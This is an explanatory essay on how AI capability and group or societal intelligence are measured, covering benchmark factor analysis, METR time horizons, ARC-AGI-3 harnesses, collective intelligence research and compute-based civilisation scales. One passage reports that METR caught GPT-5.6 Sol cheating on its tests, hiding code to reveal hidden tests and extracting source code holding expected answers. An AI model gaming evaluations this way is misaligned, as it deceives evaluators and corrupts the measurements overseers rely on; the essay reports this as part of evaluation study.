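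The later factors are small but follow a pattern. In the same paper, the second component accounts for 7 per cent and separates tests of carrying out a procedure, such as writing code, from tests of harder reasoning. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, also of Epoch AI, in which the second component mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness". The index's errors follow a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google DeepMind's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

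Researchers disagree on how many factors to keep. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance. These shares alone do not rule out a general factor, because rotation can divide one among several narrower factors. A common test keeps only factors that explain more variance than those found in random data. It suggested one factor for the 156 models, up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and five in the raw scores analysed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

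### Ability, scale or training data

A strong common factor may reflect how much developers put into a model rather than a single ability inside it. Suppose that among models of the same size, scores on different benchmarks are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that larger models do better on everything, so that the average for each size varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. Across all the models, the correlation between any two benchmarks is:

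20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.8

Across five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 84 per cent of the variance in scores. But a researcher who compared only models of the same size would find no common factor.

Scores on the index partly reflect scale. In three families of Llama models, which Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes, Ho and colleagues found that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better methods also raised the best models' ability by about 0.3 units a year at a fixed amount of compute, though that figure is uncertain, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.5.

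*Quantifying construct validity* tries to separate the two by including model size as a predictor separate from the abilities. This is better than factor analysis of the scores alone, but size is only one of the things models share. Developers tend to increase size, data and training quality together, and a model that has read more may do better on every test of what it has learned. The subtitle of *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities* therefore asks whether its factor is a sign of general intelligence or of achievement. The tests may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own strong factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

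Why benchmark scores rise together matters a great deal for forecasting how models will do on work that no benchmark covers, though it hardly matters for ranking existing models. If one ability produces all the scores, it should help with that work too. If the scores rise together because developers train for all of them, a skill that nobody trains for could stay far behind.

### A profile of ten human abilities

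*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) starts from human abilities instead of existing benchmarks. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test covers ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and memory, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a version of the hierarchy in which g stands above several broad abilities. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the AGI Score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

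Unlike the Epoch index, this scale has a definite end point, so a forecaster could say what reaching 100 would mean. The equal weights are a choice to favour breadth, and the list leaves out anything that machines can do but people cannot.

An AI system's profile of scores across different abilities is more informative than its total score. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the systems tested in 2024 and 2025 were highly proficient in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. For example, a model could answer questions better than most experts but be unable to retain what it learned a week earlier. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but the definition requires a match across the whole profile.

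*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds by changing the average. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, and lower values of p penalise uneven profiles more. Suppose one system scores 50 on all ten abilities, and another scores 90 on five of them and 10 on the rest:

| Type of average | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 50 | 30 |
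| Harmonic (p = −1) | 50 | 18 |

The paper argues that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning, so a general score should reflect it. This is persuasive for abilities that most tasks need, such as memory, but less so for abilities that few tasks need or that other software can supply. No value of p is right for every purpose, and the uneven system's score on the same results ranges from 18 to 50 depending on the value used.

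Newer systems may have different profiles, but a later test points to a related weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems play a complex board game repeatedly, and reports that the results suggest AI struggles to learn from experience.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a research group in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is how long the work takes people, not how long the AI can run.

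Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hours are easier to understand than index points, and they have a true zero. But a task that takes people twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard for a machine, and each doubling doesn't necessarily add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for these AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

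In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model the group had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

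| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier results suggested, changing the scoring rule can shift the figure by about a year and a half of progress.

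Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as asked. That may understate its ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success would credit Sol with software skills it never showed. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the result. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, but it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

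Even when models didn't cheat, the test had become too easy to give precise results. Lee points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to set a firm upper limit on its ability.

### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, replaces static puzzles with games. The player chooses actions to get through unfamiliar levels, and testers can compare the number of actions taken with the number that people need. R&D World reports that people could solve every game, while the best of the leading AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

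To play, a model needs a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game, passes on its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent in September with a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's models. With an adapter designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. The adapter preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, so the model did not have to work out the game again from the visible record. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed.

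The higher score fairly describes what Astra can do with OpenAI's software around it, which a customer could care about more than the model alone. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, because they did not get their own adapters. Both scores are far above those from March, so the improvement holds with either harness, but the choice of harness makes it uncertain how much of the remaining gap to human players the model has closed.

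Indices built from different tests can give different results as well. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis, but made significant gains on the firm's coding index. In OpenAI's own results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra led by 72.6 to 65.7 per cent.

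### How well an index predicts

The main defence of a single score is that it predicts results that were not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues tested this by cross-validation. They repeatedly set aside a tenth of the data, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing part. They report a typical error of about 10 percentage points and an R² of 0.86, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. This is good evidence that one number captures much of the difference between models. Cross-validation is a limited test of how well the score predicts performance on new tasks, however, because the formula needs some results from a benchmark before it can give that benchmark a difficulty and a slope.

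Predicting METR's time horizons is more demanding, since they come from a separate set of tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their ability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models, and checked it on the others:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has an ability of 1.60, and about three hours for GPT-5, at 2.65. Both are close to METR's figures. The overall R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real coding problems, did worse than guessing the average. Some of the agreement must come from newer models being better at nearly everything, which makes any two measures of progress correlate. But that applies to the single benchmarks too, and the index still did better than most of them.

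We can also check a forecast made in advance. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that the best models would gain 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One of their units is about 23 points on the Epoch index, judging by the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra came 13 months after GPT-5, so the projection for it is:

150 + 0.55 × 23 × 13 ÷ 12 ≈ 164

The interval runs from about 161 to 167, and Astra scored 167, so the projection was only slightly low. The conversion is rough, partly because Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index.

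A score could be easy to predict but still misleading if developers trained their models for the benchmarks themselves. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their publicity with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicized benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Epoch AI sees some evidence, however, that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

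A more serious doubt is whether results on tidy tasks carry over to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks have answers a program can mark, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely punish mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers small and biased. METR had acknowledged most of these differences between its tasks and real work, and in November 2026 it published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

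The models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a program can check each answer, but they cannot as easily train it to choose a research question. We would expect this gap if the common factor partly reflects what developers train for.

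Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in the same month, compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that extrapolations from the Epoch index and METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. The usage data are biased too, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may choose differently as the models improve. But they record the work that the forecasts are about, and a high R² on benchmarks does not resolve the discrepancy.

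## Measuring the intelligence of groups and societies

Most research and engineering is the work of many people, who build on what others did before them. To compare machines with humanity, not just with one person, a forecaster needs a measure that applies to groups.

### Adding up all human brains

The simplest method is to multiply the figure for one brain by the number of people. Kurzweil (2005), in the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, allowed 10^16 calculations per second for a brain and assumed 10 billion people:

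10^16 × 10^10 = 10^26 calculations per second

Kurzweil predicted that around 2049, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, he rates the theoretical peak of a one-kilogram computer at 10^42 calculations per second, or 10^16 times that combined total. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected the world to add about as much computing power as all human brains have every year from the early 2030s, but he thought this would still not expand our intelligence profoundly enough to count as the "singularity", his name for the time when machine intelligence transforms human life.

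The date in his price forecast now looks far too early. Shiller's figures for chip production and spending imply that $1,000 bought about 10^14 FLOP/s in 2025. If computing power per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year, the remaining 10^12-fold increase will take about 105 years.

Demographers know the world's population to within a few per cent, so nearly all the uncertainty in humanity's total computing power comes from the figure for one brain. With 8.1 billion people, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain gives a total of 8×10^22 to 8×10^26 FLOP/s. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips perform about 6×10^23 FLOP/s in 2030, which is about seven times the lowest total for humanity and less than a thousandth of the highest.

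Coordination is a more serious problem for measuring groups than the lack of an exact figure for the brain. The speeds of several machines add up to their joint performance only when each can do its part of the job without waiting for the others, and people usually have to coordinate. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) attributes the success of groups to their greater resources, including more senses, memory and ways to act, but points out that coordination and cooperation are difficult because these resources are spread among separate people.

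Guessing a quantity is one of the simplest things a group can do. Suppose 100 people guess the weight of an ox, and each guess has a typical error of 10 kilograms. If the errors are independent, the average of the guesses has a typical error of 10 ÷ √100, or 1 kilogram. If the people have influenced each other, so that their errors correlate at 0.2, the typical error is:

10 × √(0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 kilograms

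Adding more people hardly helps, because even a billion could not bring the error below about 4.5 kilograms.

People also exchange information slowly. Coupé and colleagues (2019) found that speakers of 17 languages conveyed an average of about 39 bits, or 5 bytes, per second. Paul Christiano estimates that a single brain moves about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances within itself. A thousand people in conversation are therefore very different from one brain a thousand times as large.

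Good organisation can have the opposite effect. In 1776, Adam Smith described a pin workshop where ten men, each doing one or two steps of the job, made 48,000 pins a day. He thought a man working alone could not have made 20. Each man's output rose at least 240-fold, although the total computing power of their brains was the same. Firms, markets and courts affect how well people can divide work, because they help strangers trust and pay each other. Adding up the computing power of living people's brains also leaves out tools and written knowledge, such as centuries-old calculations that engineers still use.

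### A general factor for groups

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) describes an attempt to measure the ability of groups directly. The researchers gave tests to groups and analyzed the scores with the method psychologists use to find g, the general factor in individuals' test scores. If groups that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others, their scores would have a general factor too, which the researchers called c, for collective intelligence.

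The researchers assigned 699 people to groups at random. In the first study, each group spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. It then played draughts against a computer, to test whether c, the measure of a group's general intelligence, predicted performance on a new task. In the second study, the final task was to design buildings with limited materials under strict rules.

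| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 groups of three | 152 groups of two to five |
| Variance accounted for by the first factor | 43% | 44% |
| Variance accounted for by the second factor | 18% | 20% |
| Weight of c in predicting the final task | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Weight of members' average intelligence | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The weights in the last two rows come from an analysis that used both measures together, and only those for c were statistically significant. When 63 people did the design task alone, however, their intelligence predicted their performance, with a correlation of 0.33.

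The first factor's share of the variance is similar to that of g in intelligence tests, but it sounds more impressive than it is. The average correlation between tasks in the first study was only 0.28. For five equally correlated tasks, the first component's share would be:

(1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.42

Even if five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would account for 20 per cent of their variance, and chance would raise this somewhat in a small sample. Woolley and colleagues calculated a cut-off of about 28 per cent of the variance for five tasks, below which a factor could have arisen by chance. The first factor was well above this cut-off in both studies, and the second was below it.

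Clever members did not reliably make a clever group. Over the two studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the highest scorer. It correlated at 0.26 with the members' average social sensitivity, measured by a test in which they judged mental states from photographs of other people's eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have lower c. Among the groups that wore recording badges, c correlated at −0.41 with the unevenness of speaking turns. Groups with more women tended to have higher c, with a correlation of 0.23, largely because women scored better on the eyes test. Motivation, satisfaction and group cohesion did not predict c.

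The gap between 0.15 and 0.26 is less certain than it looks, because with fewer than 200 groups the margin of error on each correlation is at least 0.14. Random assignment also makes groups more alike in average intelligence than in most other things. If people's IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √3, or about 8.7, so intelligence can account for less of the difference between groups. An organisation that puts its most able people together in one team could see a larger effect.

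### Doubts about c and the replies

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples. They found that c explained little of the variation on many of the tasks and concluded that the evidence for it was weak. Based on the loadings that *g versus c* lists for Woolley and colleagues' first study, c accounts for 53 per cent of the variance in the visual puzzles and 48 per cent in typing, but only 13 per cent in moral judgements and 10 per cent in brainstorming.

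Across eight samples, the collective intelligence factor, c, accounts for an average of about 30 per cent of the variance in group tasks, less than the 50 per cent that some statisticians recommend. When 85 people in one of the samples took an individual intelligence test, the general factor, g, also accounted for 30 per cent, so rejecting c on this ground would count against g as well.

Crede and Howardson also suspected that two statistical artefacts had made the tasks appear more closely related than they were. One was that some groups may not have tried. Suppose that scores on different tasks are unrelated among groups that make an effort, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a tenth of all groups make none and score 2 points lower on everything. The correlation between any two tasks is then:

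(0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) ≈ 0.26

This is almost as high as the 0.28 in the first study, although no group in the example has any general ability. The other artefact arises because a group's results partly reflect what its members could do alone. Their individual abilities may therefore produce correlations that have nothing to do with how they work together.

The example shows only that lack of effort could produce such correlations. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data support neither explanation and that their critics had misinterpreted how strongly c relates to the tasks, but they agreed that the tests need improvement. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argued that no single factor can predict how effective a team is, because leadership, communication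 and decision-making skill all affect its performance.

Whether a study finds c has depended heavily on who runs it. *g versus c* reviewed 14 studies up to 2019 and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce c had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. In one independent study, Barlow and Dennis gave groups working together online four tasks: brainstorming, choosing among alternatives, negotiating, and a more complex task that combined all three (LSE Business Review, *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, 2017). Only half of the correlations between the tasks were positive. The choice of tasks may partly explain this result, because researchers have little evidence that these tasks measure ability reliably.

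Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta did find a general factor in their groups, but attributed it to the members' own intelligence. They calculated that average individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. *g versus c*, a review, reports a correlation between average IQ and c of 0.32 in independent studies and 0.10 in those by Woolley and her collaborators. It also finds that performance on separate tasks correlates at 0.26 with c and 0.06 with average IQ. But the 0.06 figure comes from five samples, and three earlier reviews put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28.

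The strongest support for c comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and c accounted for 44 per cent of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how the members worked together was about twice as important for predicting c as their individual skill.

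A sample this large makes it unlikely that the original correlations were a fluke, but it does not resolve the complaint about independent studies. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that Riedl and colleagues pooled only their own studies, about half of them unpublished, and left out tests by other researchers. Rowe and colleagues also cite a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several factors for tasks such as planning, creative work and settling conflicts. In their own study of 29 student groups, Rowe and colleagues found that two factors fitted the data better than one. They interpreted these as the group versions of acquired knowledge and the ability to solve new problems.

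Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), two of whom had helped pool the studies, have since also proposed a more complicated structure in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*. In a data set of the same size, they found that a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted best. It fitted especially well for groups that had worked together for some time. A hierarchical model can still have a general factor at the top, as most models of individual intelligence do.

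The finding that has held up best is that groups that do well on one structured task tend to do somewhat better on others. A group's performance seems to depend on how its members work together as well as on how able they are, but their ability probably matters more than the 2010 results suggested. These findings don't provide a scale of group intelligence with a unit and a zero. The research also covers only small teams, mostly in laboratories, and those teams had no time to develop institutions or pass skills to successors.

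### How a society can lose a skill

Most of what a society can do comes from cumulative culture, in which people learn skills from others, improve them and pass them on. After enough generations, people can do things that none of them could have invented alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the number of people who share their knowledge limits how complex a skill can become, and that a society can lose skills if that number falls.

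His main example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than the mainlanders. They did not make bone tools or catch scaled fish, though archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites.

In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better through luck or insight. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody surpasses the old expert. The average skill changes in each generation by:

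change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how much a typical learner falls short of the expert, β is how much learners vary, and N is the number of people who share the skill. Suppose that α is 9 and β is 1:

| People who share the skill | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 400 | −2.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.1 |
| 40,000 | +2.2 |

A group of 4,000 slowly loses this skill, while a group of 40,000 improves it, although the people in both are equally good at learning. For a simpler skill, with an α of 5, about 85 people are enough to keep it. Because the formula uses the logarithm of N, ability does not grow in proportion to the number of brains. When β is 1, doubling the population adds 0.69 to the change per generation, whatever its starting size.

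The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on environment than on population size, because people who risk starvation if a hunt fails need more elaborate equipment. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fishing because other food gave them more energy for less work. If so, the change was a sensible choice rather than a loss of ability. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) added that children in hunter-gatherer societies learn largely from their parents rather than from the best expert in the whole population, and that surveys of these societies generally find no relation between population size and tool complexity.

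Henrich and others replied that a census of one community can miss how many people exchange ideas, including people in neighbouring communities, and that this is the number that matters. It is easier to count on islands. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten societies in Oceania from before they had much contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Islands with more people generally had more types, though the sample is small, and Hawaii had only about five times as many types as Malekula with 250 times the population.

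Experiments avoid the problem of different environments but last only hours or days. Derex and colleagues (2013) taught groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people to draw an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net on a computer. Larger groups forgot less, made improvements more often and were more likely to keep both skills. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) set up chains of learners who could learn image editing from one person in the previous generation or, in the other condition, from five. With five teachers, skill rose over the generations. In a second experiment, on tying difficult knots, skill fell in both conditions but fell less with five teachers.

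Fay and colleagues (2019) found the reverse with paper planes. Flight distances improved over the generations when people could study one plane from the previous round, but not when they could study two or four. Seeing more planes gave people access to better designs, but the researchers suggested that people could not remember enough of what they saw to pick out and copy the best. Results therefore depend on the task and on how people learn, as well as on the number of people.

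Derex and Boyd (2016) kept group size fixed and varied how the members were connected. In a computer game about developing a medicine, members of six-person groups who could all see each other's work tended to settle on the same approach. Groups divided into pairs that only occasionally exchanged members explored different approaches and combined them into better solutions. Summing the computing power of the six brains would give the same total in both cases. This is stronger evidence against using that sum to measure a group's intelligence than the Tasmanian case, where the disputed causes include climate, diet and choice.

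### Whether problem-solving power lies in civilisation

François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, used facts like these in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued against the idea that a machine slightly smarter than people would design an even smarter one, and so on, until machines were far smarter than us.

Chollet argued that a human brain can do little by itself. A child who grows up without other people does not even learn to speak fluently. Most people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve exceptional problems, because that also takes suitable circumstances. He concluded that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and other people. No individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own, so he saw no reason to expect a single machine to do so. Civilisation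 does improve itself, but he argued that this has not caused an intelligence explosion, because each advance makes the next one harder or reveals another bottleneck.

The writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in *The New Yorker* in 2021. He observed that people with an IQ of 130 or 160 have never found a way to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating an intelligence greater than their own. He thought repeated self-improvement made sense only for civilisation as a whole. People 10,000 years ago could learn as well as we can, but we have inherited better tools for thinking. Arabic numerals, for example, make long multiplication far easier than Roman numerals do.

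The comparison of IQs is the weakest part of Chiang's case. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls it relatively simplistic in The Intrinsic Perspective, although he shares Chiang's doubts about machines far beyond human intelligence. Engineers routinely rewrite part of a program and test the result on a thousand copies, which nobody can do with a brain. Our failure to improve brains is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to improve programs.

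Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in 2017 that the brain must matter a great deal, because human civilisation does not make every brain capable of human achievements. Chimpanzees raised in human homes by psychologists did not learn to talk. A modest change in brains since our common ancestor with chimpanzees was enough to make civilisation possible. He also cited DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human players by learning from games against itself, without studying any of the games that people had recorded over centuries.

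Go is a favourable example for Yudkowsky because a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer, whereas a chemist or an engineer has to wait for experiments. The comparison with chimpanzees is stronger, but compatible with much of what Chollet wrote. If ability depends on both a brain and a culture, and each is almost useless without the other, it makes no sense to ask how much comes from each.

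The argument from civilisation also applies only to a machine that has to work alone. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of what our culture has recorded. Developers can run many copies of one model, give each a different part of a job, and let them share results much faster than people can talk. The copies would have their own coordination problems, and they might all make the same mistakes, as in the example of the ox. But together they would be more like a society than an isolated genius, so the limits on one human brain are a poor guide to what they could do.

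### Patents, productivity and research per worker

If computing power does not determine what a society can do, an alternative is to measure what it produces. Economists have several such measures, most of which have a true zero and a clear unit, unlike IQ and c. But each one measures something other than the ability to solve problems.

Patents are the easiest output to count. The United States granted about 62,000 patents for inventions in 1980 and about 352,000 in 2020, nearly six times as many, but American problem-solving did not improve that much. Part of the increase went to foreign inventors, and changes in the law and in business strategy gave companies more reason to file. A few patents are very valuable and most are worth very little, but a simple count gives them equal weight. It also leaves out inventions that companies keep secret and mathematical theorems, which cannot be patented.

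Productivity, or output per hour of work, covers much more of the economy. But a country can raise it by finding oil or buying more machines. Accounting rules matter too. Ireland's measured output rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved valuable assets there on paper. Economists try to remove some of these effects by calculating total factor productivity, which is the growth left over after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital. If output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and capital accounts for a third of income, what remains is:

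3 − (⅓ × 3) − (⅔ × 1) ≈ 1.3 per cent

The remainder includes new ideas, but also better management, changes in regulation, and every error in the other three numbers.

Research per worker comes closer to what a forecaster wants. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate of total factor productivity by the amount of research, which they measured by spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. From the 1930s to the early 21st century, research effort in the United States rose 23-fold, while the growth produced per unit of research fell by a factor of 41:

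23 ÷ 41 ≈ 0.56

Economic growth from new ideas was about half as fast at the end of the period, despite the extra research. They also found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The 41-fold decline in this measure probably occurred because the easier discoveries came first, not because researchers became less intelligent. They had better education and vastly better computers than their predecessors. Firms may also have spent more of their research budgets on competing for customers. The measure depends on both the ability of researchers and the difficulty of the remaining problems, and economists have no independent measure of that difficulty. The decline supports Chollet's point that better research tools do not necessarily make progress accelerate. But these researchers were all human, so we cannot tell from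 the historical record what would happen if the number of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of chips.

### Rating civilisations in brain-equivalents

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, returns to computing power, but starts with energy instead of population. In 1964, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much as its planet receives from its star, a Type II uses the whole output of the star, and a Type III uses that of a galaxy. Sharma converts power into computation, and then into brains:

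brain-equivalents = share of power used for computing × total power × FLOP per joule ÷ FLOP/s of one brain

He assumes that hardware performs 10^12 FLOP per joule in ordinary use and that a brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s.

| Civilisation | Total power in watts | Brain-equivalents if all of it runs computers | Brain-equivalents if 1 per cent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 2024–25 | 2×10^13 | 2×10^9 | 2×10^7 |
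| Type I | 10^16 | 10^12 | 10^10 |
| Type II | 3.8×10^26 | 3.8×10^22 | 3.8×10^20 |
| Type III | 4×10^37 | 4×10^33 | 4×10^31 |

The scale rates the machines a civilisation could run on its energy but leaves out its people's thinking, which is a large omission on today's Earth. At 20 watts each, 8.1 billion brains use about 1.6×10^11 watts, less than 1 per cent of the world's power. By Sharma's figures, they perform 8×10^25 FLOP/s, four times as much as his machines would using all the world's power.

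Data centres used about 4.7×10^10 watts in 2024, or 0.24 per cent of the world's power. Sharma subtracts the energy for cooling and other overheads, and assumes that AI accounts for 5 to 30 per cent of the rest. This gives 1.8×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s, or between 180,000 and 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Elsewhere in the paper, he puts present capacity at tens of millions of brain-equivalents. The higher figure probably comes from the row for 1 per cent of the world's power. That is about four times the share that data centres use, and it includes power for work other than AI.

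Sharma warns that a brain-equivalent is a rough measure, and that running 10^16 FLOP/s on a chip would not reproduce a human mind. He describes the totals as upper limits on physical capacity, and puts their combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain would make every count in the table ten times higher.

He also says that the scale does not measure who has access to the computing power, which he thinks may matter most. It does not measure what the computers do either. Two civilisations with the same energy and hardware would get the same rating, even if one used its machines to develop medicines and the other had no useful software.
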